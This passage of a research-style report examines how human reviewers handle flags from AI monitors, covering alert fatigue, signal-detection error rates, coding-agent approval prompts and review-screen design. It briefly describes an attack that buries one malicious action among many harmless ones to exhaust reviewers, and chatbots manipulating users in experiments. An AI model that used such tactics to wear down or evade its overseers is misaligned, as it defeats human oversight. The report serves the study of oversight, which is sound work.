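Turan also simulated an attacker who tries to wear the reviewer out with harmless actions and hides one malicious action among them. When the reviewer received 88% of the harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the reviewer received 26%, the attack didn't begin to succeed until there were about 100. A low threshold could therefore let an attacker, or an agent that behaves like one, use up the reviewer's attention.

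### What people mean by alert fatigue

People use "alert fatigue" for several problems. Reviewers may stop believing a monitor that is usually wrong (the cry-wolf effect), become less attentive during a long session, or not have enough hours to read every flag. Any of these could reduce the catches in the example from 76 to 57, but each shows up differently in the data.

| Cause | Flags read | Unsafe outputs caught | Safe outputs rejected | d′ on the flags read |
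|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief raises her criterion | 5,090 | 57 | about 150 | 2.12 |
| Attention declines | 5,090 | 57 | about 500 | 1.53 |
| Hours run out after three-quarters of the flags | about 3,820 | 57 | about 375 | 2.12 |

A reviewer who disbelieves flags should have both fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Her disbelief should also depend on how accurate the monitor has been, so she might dismiss flags from one unreliable rule while still reading the others carefully. If that rule improves, she should start taking its flags seriously again, though perhaps slowly.

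Part of this disbelief is reasonable. The original threshold gave about 22 false flags for each true one, and the lower threshold gives about 53. Suppose a miss is about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, which would make her original criterion the best one. With the lower threshold, she should demand evidence about 2.4 times as strong before objecting. Her hit rate would fall to about 67% and the total catches to 63, even if she were never tired or careless, because she treats all flags alike, including the weak ones that the lower threshold added.

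Attention declines as people spend longer reviewing, so a team can check for this by comparing results early and late in a session, and before and after a break, while keeping the share of true flags constant. The table is based on the assumption that only discrimination suffers, but the criterion can also shift, and Stanislaw and Todorov say it usually does with factory inspectors. The timing of changes in results is therefore a better sign of declining attention than d′ alone.

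A shortage of reviewer hours should be the easiest problem to see when it leaves flags unread, but hurried reviewers can hide it by clearing flags without reading them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, defines the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, so clearing every flag unread would bring the rate to zero. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, people described giving up on reviewing the information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. Their approvals would look like decisions in a log, but review times of a few seconds on long cases would suggest that they hadn't read them properly.

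Reviewers may also learn less from a queue with few true flags. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes work by Dutt and colleagues in which people learned to judge simulated security alarms. One group trained on a set in which 52% of the alarms were true, and another on a set in which 12% were. On a final test in which 32% of the alarms were true, the first group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms.

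### Acting on a flag and relying on silence

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), following the work of Joachim Meyer, treats the two as somewhat independent. It uses signal detection theory to measure each, comparing the person's cutoff after an alarm, and after silence, with the best cutoff for that situation.

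At the example's original threshold, one flagged output in 23 is unsafe, and about one unflagged output in 9,800 is. A reviewer who saw both kinds should demand evidence about 440 times as strong before objecting to an unflagged output. If she demanded equally strong evidence for both, she would be complying too little, relying too little, or both.

People who judge only flags have to rely on the monitor, because they never see the outputs it doesn't flag. A radiologist who reads every scan risks relying too much on the AI, as the British breast-screening readers seem to have done when it failed to mark a cancer.

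False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, and misses should mainly weaken reliance. Researchers disagree about which does more damage overall. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) reports that earlier experiments often found false alarms more harmful than misses to both performance and trust. But most of those experiments used difficult tasks, in which people may not notice the machine's misses. Madhavan and colleagues found that misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust when both were easy to see.

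Müller cites research in which an object detector's mistakes reduced people's performance without reducing their trust, so asking reviewers whether they trust a monitor doesn't show how it affects their error rates. A false alarm can also make a miss worse. In a fault-detection experiment by Müller and colleagues, an AI that missed a fault while highlighting a harmless area did more damage than the separate effects of the two mistakes combined.

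When people review flags, false alarms probably affect their behaviour more than misses do, because they see every false flag but rarely hear about a miss. This difference in visibility doesn't make misses any less harmful.

### Clinical alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions and reminds them of vaccines and tests. Clinicians override 49% to 96% of these alerts, according to research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Many overrides are justified, so these figures aren't miss rates.

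Ancker and colleagues tried to separate overload from a gradual loss of response to familiar alerts. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

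The number of patients or visits per year made no significant difference. This counts against the explanation that clinicians simply lacked time, although a yearly total is a poor measure of time pressure in a single visit. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also didn't decline over the following months. The result for repeated reminders fits the cry-wolf effect best, since clinicians had already seen the same message and often dismissed it.

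The study compares clinicians who differed in other ways, so it can't show that cutting reminders would raise acceptance. Clinicians with more reminders may have had sicker patients, although the analysis adjusted for this. Those who got more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which is evidence against the idea that more alerts lower acceptance. Nobody judged which reminders deserved acceptance, so we can't tell whether clinicians who accepted fewer had a higher criterion or worse discrimination.

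Earlier evidence is just as mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In a British study described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who got fewer than ten, and reported a greater loss of vigilance.

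*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored or disabled alarms that could have signalled a patient's decline. Asking people whether they feel fatigued can miss the worst cases. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the record system's alerts didn't fatigue staff because staff didn't rely on them.

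### Alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the alerts at a working centre. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, report 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day for one such centre, of which 0.01% were true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Even at one minute per alert, reading every alert on the quietest day would take 400 hours, the work of 50 people on eight-hour shifts.

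Another 49% of the alerts correctly detected the activity the rule described, but that activity had a legitimate business reason. For a reviewer who has to decide whether a case is unsafe, these alerts are false flags that take time to clear, although a security engineer might say they worked.

AI companies have a similar shortage of reviewers. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. If 100 of the transcripts flagged each week were seriously unsafe and people read 50 at random, they would come across an unsafe one about every 20 weeks. In practice, automated filters choose the 50, so what people catch depends mostly on the filters, and training the readers could hardly change the overall miss rate.

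### Approval prompts for coding agents

Coding agents often ask users for permission before running a command. The industry calls it approval fatigue when users stop reading these requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were safe.

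A better test used prompts with a known answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The fall in the hit rate from 17% to 5% fits declining attention. It also fits the cry-wolf effect, because the testers had approved a long series of harmless prompts. But neither is needed to explain most of the misses, since the testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. Showing fewer prompts might restore the hit rate to 17%, which is still very poor.

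Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own code, so people may do better at work than the testers did. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate, so the experiment doesn't show how well the testers could tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. The commands that auto mode allowed were apparently harder for people too, so the independence assumption can be wrong in practice.

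Some users respond to the prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, which changing the number of prompts wouldn't fix. The reports cover only sessions that went wrong, so they can't show how risky it is to turn prompts off.

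Fewer manual approvals don't always mean less oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often but interrupted the agent more often too. They may have shifted their attention from individual commands to the work as a whole.

### Choosing what reaches reviewers

A team can change the number of flags, their order, or the number of people who read them. The effects below are on the final result, after the reviewers' decisions.

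| Choice | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the monitor's threshold | The monitor misses more, but reviewers may miss fewer | Usually fall |
| Rank the flags | Fall if time is short and the order is informative | Change little for the same number of flags read |
| Group similar flags | Fall if reviewers use the saved time well, but one wrong clearance can cover a whole group | Fall if it saves repeated errors, but one wrong objection can cover a whole group |
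| Read a random sample | Rise if it replaces reading everything | Fall, because reviewers read fewer flags |
| Add staff | Fall if hours or attention are short | Usually rise, because people read more flags |
| Close some flags automatically | The closure rule adds some, but reviewers may miss fewer | Usually fall |

The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Even if the lower threshold in the example didn't affect the reviewer, it would add four catches and about 300 false alarms. Before counting the extra 100 hours, it is worthwhile only if one miss is worse than 75 false alarms. A team can test whether the load affects reviewers by randomly assigning them to long or short queues and comparing both error rates on cases with known answers.

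Ranking lets reviewers start with the most suspicious flags and stop when their time runs out. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight sets of security alerts in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*. Their ranking gave more weight to alerts that were severe, rare or irregular, that came in clusters, or that occurred with different kinds of alert on the same machine. Its area under the ROC curve averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone.

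Suppose reviewers have time for only 2,088 of the 5,090 flags in the example. If they picked flags at random, they would see about 39 of the 95 unsafe cases. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, they would see about 68 with a ranking whose area under the ROC curve is 0.72, and about 91 with one whose area is 0.92. Ranking by the monitor's own score would select the same flags as the original threshold, including 90 of the unsafe cases. A ranking can do better only if it uses information that the score leaves out. Uetz and colleagues tested their ranking on recorded alerts, mostly from test networks, and not with analysts at work.

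Grouping is most useful when one cause produces many flags. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules for detecting network attacks, found that rules without a limit on repeated alerts caused significantly more work. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a system that groups alerts by how the suspicious program started, and reports six times as many true alerts for each false one. In the example with the lower threshold, the same improvement would reduce the false flags for each true one from 53 to about nine. But an unsafe case can resemble the harmless ones in its group, so reviewers need to see how the cases differ.

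A random sample of unflagged outputs measures the monitor's misses but catches very few of them. With the original threshold, half of the ten misses are among the 3,002 outputs just below it, so sampling only those outputs would find misses about 16 times as often as sampling all unflagged outputs. A team that ranks its flags should also read a few low-ranked ones at random, or it won't know whether real problems are ranked too low.

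More staff would solve a shortage of reviewing hours. If enough people shared the 5,090 flags to keep the hit rate at 80%, the team would catch 76 unsafe outputs, four more than with the original threshold, and each extra catch would take 25 more hours. Shorter turns might also help reviewers stay attentive. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, but doesn't test these measures on people who oversee agents. Extra staff wouldn't fix reviewers' distrust of the flags, because each person would still see 53 false flags for every true one.

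Automatic closure adds another check, so its hit rate is multiplied by the others. Suppose a closure rule applied to the 5,090 flags keeps 95% of the true ones and closes 80% of the false ones. Reviewers would receive about 1,090 flags and, with a hit rate of 80%, catch 72 unsafe outputs. They would catch as many with the original threshold, but would have to read about twice as much.

The rule's own misses can be hard to see. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that learns to close harmless alerts from analysts' past decisions, and reports that it has a low miss rate. That figure would understate the true rate if the same decisions were also used as the correct answers.

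Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both error rates for an earlier version of its classifier. A fast check wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a small set of real cases. Adding a slower check of the actions it blocked cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 100 of 100,000 actions were dangerous, the slower check would avoid about 780 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it let through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% interval is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

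Closure rules also tend to outlast the problem they were meant to solve. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule raised too many false alarms, its maintainers often added an exclusion, which stops the rule from alerting in a particular circumstance. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when no other rule covered the same method of attack.

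The study doesn't count attacks that got through, but 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name would apply to any program whose author chose the right filename. A team that closes flags automatically should give each closure rule an expiry date and a named owner, and keep reading a random sample of the closed flags.

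## Designing the review screen

Reviewers can judge only what the screen shows them. When a coding agent requests permission to delete a folder, the screen might show every step that led to the request, a short summary, or just the monitor's verdict. That choice can change how many unsafe cases reviewers catch, how many safe ones they reject, and how long they take. Many experiments on review screens report only overall accuracy or trust, but some give enough detail to calculate both error rates.

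### How much of an agent's work to show

An agent's trace is the record of what it did, such as the pages it opened and its stated reasons for opening them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people use traces to check Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

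In the first study, people used the ordinary trace, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those people noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, text that linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

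| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers not accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 8% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% | 17% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 0% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the checklist may just have had easier tasks. But people's explanations for their misses suggest a weakness in showing only the steps. They often wrote that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page.

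For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace, so that clicking an item took people to the relevant step. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary trace. Their overall accuracy was 77% with the new screen and 73% with the ordinary trace. The counts below follow from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist |
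|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People found errors faster with the new screen but didn't find more, and they were more confident in their judgments when they missed one. With so few people, the difference in time could be due to chance, and the difference in confidence is only just larger than chance would explain.

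The checklist may have caused some of that misplaced confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so the screen showed a green tick for any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met. A safer design might list the requirements and link each one to the evidence, but leave the reviewer to tick them.

A screen can also show an account of how carefully an AI checked its own work. In the September 2026 restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, longer accounts raised one AI reviewer's false rejections from 58% to 96%, while it still caught the errors. All the reviewers were language models, so the result is only a hypothesis about people, who might find a long account reassuring and miss more errors. A team could test this by giving the same cases to two groups of reviewers, one with the account and one without.

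### Watching an agent as it works

Supervising an agent live is harder than checking a finished task, because the evidence keeps changing. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 16 kinds of dark pattern, manipulative designs such as a pre-ticked box for sharing your data. People either used the websites themselves or watched a recording of Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a browser, doing the task. Viewers could pause the recording and skip an action to show they disagreed with it.

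Across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation an average of about 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. The rate rose for ten designs, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. It rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes.

Yet the supervisors noticed manipulation less often, reporting no awareness of it in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen, which the researchers call attentional tunnelling. Supervisors often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them.

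That is a cautious strategy, and it probably causes more false alarms. These avoidance rates cover only manipulative designs, so they don't measure how often people would stop an agent on an honest website. Some of the improvement could come from a lower criterion rather than better discrimination.

The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight people said they switched between the two and often missed actions, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Showing the reason next to each action, along with the main alternatives the agent passed over, might help with both problems. This would also give people more to read, so it needs testing.

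### Queue order and the AI's verdict

The best evidence on verdicts comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing triage agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) recruited 167 security analysts to judge 25 emails each. Bono works at Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order, without any AI. The 56 in the "aware" group first saw the emails that the agent had called malicious, along with its verdicts and explanations. The 59 in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had arranged them.

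The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added some errors. Each queue had five malicious emails, one of which the agent wrongly called harmless, and 20 harmless emails, one of which it wrongly called malicious. The aware group knew that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Control analysts who judged it malicious | Aware analysts who judged it malicious |
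|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Correct | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious | Wrong | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless | Correct | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 48% | 54% |

The agent's "not malicious" verdicts cut false alarms from 35% to 14% when they were correct, but raised misses from 17% to 46% when they were wrong. The differences on emails that the agent called malicious were not significant.

Weighting these figures by the number of emails of each kind gives the rates for the whole queue.

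| Who decides | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 82% | 36% |
| Analysts with its verdicts | 81% | 16% |
| The agent alone | 80% | 5% |
| Analysts with its verdicts, who see only the emails it calls malicious | 70% | 3% |

When the analysts saw the verdicts, they raised less than half as many false alarms, and their overall hit rate didn't change. But they still raised three times as many false alarms as the agent alone would have, and caught almost no more errors. Bono inserted the errors, so the agent's performance in real use could be better or worse.

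Bono concludes that the analysts did not accept the "malicious" verdicts without checking, partly because the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. But most of the aware group's malicious emails were at the front of the queue, and people may spend longer on the first few cases in any task. The blind group could help separate the effects of order and verdict, but the paper doesn't report that group's error rates or times for each kind of email.

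The trial estimates how much each feature contributed to speed. If the agent made no errors and analysts read only the emails it called malicious, they would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. With the inserted errors and 20% of emails malicious, they would find 3.1 times as many. Depending on the assumptions, 78% to 87% of the gain came from not reading the other emails, and the rest came from seeing the verdicts and explanations. Reordering a queue that analysts still read to the end would therefore not achieve most of this gain.

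A team that samples cleared cases to look for the monitor's misses should hide the monitor's verdict from the people who read them. Bono argues that analysts gain little from reading the emails that the agent calls harmless, because they usually agree with it, but this is true only when they can see its verdict. Control analysts, who couldn't see it, caught about 43 of the 52 malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared.

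### Showing the verdict before or after a first judgement

A screen can also hide the verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yin and co-workers in which physicians made more accurate diagnoses when the AI's advice came after their own first diagnosis. It also cites work by Fogliato and co-workers in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings from the start, because those who judged first rarely changed their minds. In the heart-sound study, by contrast, people who judged first gave up their own answers too easily.

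Another option is to show the AI's assessment only when it disagrees with the reviewer. Kim and colleagues tested this with fifty pharmacists, who checked whether pictures of pills matched the prescription. In one condition, they saw the AI's assessment before deciding. In another, they saw it only if it conflicted with their decision, which they could then confirm or change. When the AI wrongly disagreed with pharmacists who had accepted the correct pills, their trust fell by about two points more, on a 100-point scale, than when they had seen the same kind of mistake before deciding. The paper reports trust but not error rates, so it doesn't show which timing is better.

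Wrong challenges would be common where unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of unsafe outputs and 10% of safe ones, the monitor flags 90% of unsafe outputs and 2% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Among 10,000 outputs, 100 of them unsafe, the monitor would challenge about 196 of her acceptances, and about 178 of those challenges would be wrong. It would also challenge about 978 of her rejections, and only about eight of those challenges would be wrong. She might reasonably learn to ignore challenges to her acceptances, and then she would miss the roughly 18 unsafe outputs they could have helped her catch.

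Whichever timing the team prefers, recording both the first and the final judgement also shows how often the verdict leads a reviewer to correct an error and how often it leads her to abandon a correct answer.

### Highlighting part of the case

Highlights direct reviewers to the evidence behind a verdict, such as a line in a log or an area in a scan. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tested highlights on pictures of chocolate moulds in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. People had five seconds to decide whether any of the 81 bars in a mould was faulty. A simulated AI always gave its verdict first, and in half the trials the screen also showed a red box around the supposed fault.

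The table gives the error rates from the second of two experiments, which had 30 participants and used faults that were hard to see.

| Mould | AI's verdict and box | Errors with the verdict only | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | "Faulty", box on the fault | 33% | 2% |
| Faulty | "Faulty", box in the wrong place | 29% | 54% |
| Faulty | "Okay", no box | 43% | 51% |
| Intact | "Faulty", box on an intact bar | 10% | 7% |
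| Intact | "Okay", no box | 3% | 2% |

Errors on faulty moulds are misses, and errors on intact moulds are false alarms. Only the changes in the first two rows were significant. Misses almost disappeared when the box was in the right place and nearly doubled when it was in the wrong place. Eye tracking may explain the extra misses, because people looked at the real fault in 54% of trials when the box was in the wrong place, compared with 75% when there was no box. Many apparently checked the box, saw an intact bar and decided that the whole mould was fine, even though the AI had correctly called it faulty.

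When results are weighted by how often each kind of trial occurred, the boxes cut misses from 34% to 17%, while false alarms stayed at about 4% or 5%. Average decision time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. On moulds that the AI correctly called faulty, 82% of the boxes were in the right place. If people reacted to each box as they did here, the boxes would reduce misses on those moulds as long as more than about 45% were in the right place. The first experiment had easier faults and showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

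Reading a log is very different from finding a flaw in a picture within five seconds, and a highlighted command may need more interpretation than a highlighted fracture. The same risk probably applies to logs, though, because a reviewer who finds the highlighted command harmless may not read the rest. A test of highlights should therefore include unsafe cases in which the dangerous step is outside the highlight.

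### Showing how sure the AI is

Some screens show the AI's confidence next to its recommendation, in the hope that reviewers will check doubtful cases more carefully. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 pharmacists in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Each pharmacist checked 100 pictures of filled pill bottles without AI and 100 with it. When using the AI, half of the pharmacists saw four boxes showing whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. The other half saw the same boxes and a chart of the probabilities from 50 runs of the AI's prediction.

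Lester and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong advice. Combining them gives both error rates for each screen.

| Screen | Wrong drugs rejected | Correct drugs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 81.2% | 5.4% | 2.49 | 0.36 |
| Match boxes | 90.5% | 4.6% | 3.00 | 0.19 |
| Match boxes and uncertainty chart | 95.0% | 7.6% | 3.08 | −0.11 |

The AI's advice seems to have improved discrimination, but the uncertainty chart mainly made pharmacists readier to reject a bottle. At the 1.5% dispensing error rate that Lester and colleagues cite, the chart would add about 43 false alarms for each extra wrong drug caught, if the study's results held in ordinary work. Many pharmacies would accept that, because missing a wrong drug is much worse than raising a false alarm.

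Each pharmacist saw only two bottles for which the AI had approved the wrong drug. Pharmacists who saw the chart rejected 25 of 30 (83.3%), and those who saw only the match boxes rejected 23 of 30 (76.7%). Lester and colleagues describe the chart as a safeguard against bad advice because of this difference, but it is much too small to support the claim.

The pharmacists with the chart were also usually faster than those with only the match boxes, except when the AI wrongly rejected a correct drug. The match boxes alone saved no time compared with having no AI.

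*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* reports that the chart had raised pharmacists' trust in the AI by the end of the same experiment. But pharmacists who saw the chart rejected 5.9% of the correct bottles that the AI had approved, compared with 0.8% for those who didn't.

### Warnings and required answers

A warning can appear before the reviewer starts or at the moment of danger, and the screen can require an answer before she can continue. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in a study of 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. At set points, the chatbot tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand.

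A control group got no help. Two groups learned about manipulation in advance, and two got a warning whenever a separate monitor detected it. One group in each pair also had to give a response. This technique, called cognitive forcing, aims to make people think before they continue.

| Screen | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, with a written response required | 63.0% |

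Only the simple warning did significantly better than no help. Requiring a written response brought no clear benefit, but the two warning groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the writing did harm. Earlier evidence is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias in one-off decisions. They also cite a study of 373 people in which three versions of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

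People could also flag the chatbot's messages as manipulative, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one. If the researchers had counted only flags, they would have concluded that the warnings did nothing. A reviewer's decision to allow or stop a case is therefore a better measure than whether they use an optional report button. The compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so they can't rule out that the warnings also made people more suspicious of good advice.

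In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in everyday use. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users used a browser extension that sent each exchange to a second AI model for checking. A small label under the reply showed whether the model had found a problem, and people could click it for an explanation and highlighted evidence. Nearly all participants reported being more aware of AI's possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour. Self-reported awareness doesn't measure hits or false alarms, so the study can't show whether people judged the replies any better.

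The extension also showed a label when it found no problem. The phishing trial suggests that a wrong "all clear" may do more damage than a false alarm. A team could test whether reviewers miss fewer unsafe cases when the screen shows no label unless the tool finds a problem.

The answers a screen allows also affect error rates. If the only choices are "safe" and "unsafe", a reviewer who can't tell has to guess. The second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let people answer that they didn't have enough information, which was a correct answer for some tasks. A team that offers this option needs to count its use separately for safe and unsafe cases. Otherwise, a screen could seem to reduce both errors only because reviewers gave fewer verdicts.

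### A worked test of two screens

Suppose 20 reviewers check every output of an AI system, and their team wants to know when to show the monitor's verdict. Screen A shows it from the start, while Screen B shows it only after the reviewer makes a first judgement. The screens are otherwise identical, so the test isolates the effect of timing.

Each reviewer judges 100 cases on each screen, half of them unsafe. The monitor's verdict is wrong for ten of the 50 unsafe cases and ten of the 50 safe ones. As in a training trial, the team balances the order of the screens and the two sets of cases, and no reviewer sees a case twice. The team records each final decision and how long the reviewer took to make it after opening the case. The results below are invented.

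| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases caught when the monitor is right | 90% | 90% |
| Unsafe cases caught when the monitor is wrong | 30% | 70% |
| Safe cases rejected when the monitor is right | 5% | 6% |
| Safe cases rejected when the monitor is wrong | 60% | 40% |
| Average time per case | 60 seconds | 75 seconds |

Over the whole test, reviewers catch 78% of unsafe cases with Screen A and 86% with Screen B. They wrongly reject 16% of safe cases with Screen A and 13% with Screen B. Screen B seems better on both measures. The team can use the mixed probit model described earlier, with the screen in place of training, to estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

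However, the monitor was wrong on a fifth of the test cases, far more than in live work. If it flags 90% of unsafe outputs and 2% of safe ones in live work, the hit rate for Screen A is 90% × 90% + 10% × 30% = 84%. The same calculation gives 88% for Screen B. The false-alarm rates are about 6.1% for Screen A and 6.7% for Screen B. Screen B still catches more unsafe outputs, but it no longer has fewer false alarms.

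Time per case also matters, because reviewers can't stop outputs they don't get to. The next table applies these rates to 10,000 outputs, 100 of them unsafe.

| | Screen A | Screen B | Screen B with Screen A's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs read | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Hours of review | 167 | 208 | 167 |
| Unsafe outputs caught | 84 | 88 | about 70 |
| Safe outputs rejected | about 604 | about 661 | about 529 |

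If the team can pay for the extra 42 hours that Screen B needs, each additional catch comes with about ten more hours of reading and 14 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is. If the team can't add hours and reviewers take outputs in random order, reviewers using Screen B leave 2,000 outputs unread and catch 14 fewer unsafe ones than they would with Screen A, despite a higher hit rate on the outputs they read.

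## Checking reviewers during live work

People discover most false alarms during live work, because they usually recheck a decision after someone objects to it. For example, a developer may complain that a reviewer blocked a harmless command, or a banned user may appeal. When a reviewer passes an unsafe case, nobody has a reason to recheck it, so people discover the miss only if it later causes visible harm.

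Suppose the invented reviewer judges 10,000 live cases at the rates she had before training, and 100 of the cases are unsafe. She objects to 1,050. Her team rechecks all of these and finds 60 unsafe and 990 safe. If unsafe cases are rare, almost all the cases she passed must be safe, so the team can estimate her false-alarm rate well. Dividing 990 by the 9,940 cases not known to be unsafe gives 9.96%, close to the true rate of 10%.

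But her hit rate also depends on how many unsafe cases she passed. It is 100% if she passed none and only 10% if she passed 540. The team can't tell from her objections which is closer to the truth, so it has to look for misses among the cases she passed.

### Why agreement and override rates can't replace the two error rates

Many teams watch the override rate, the share of AI results that reviewers change, because their software logs it automatically. But it mixes hits with false alarms:

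override rate = pH + (1 − p)F

Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI results are wrong, so p, the share of results that are wrong, is 5%. A reviewer who overrides exactly those 50 has an override rate of 5% and agrees with the AI 95% of the time. A reviewer who overrides 50 results at random has the same rates but catches, on average, only 2.5 of the wrong results.

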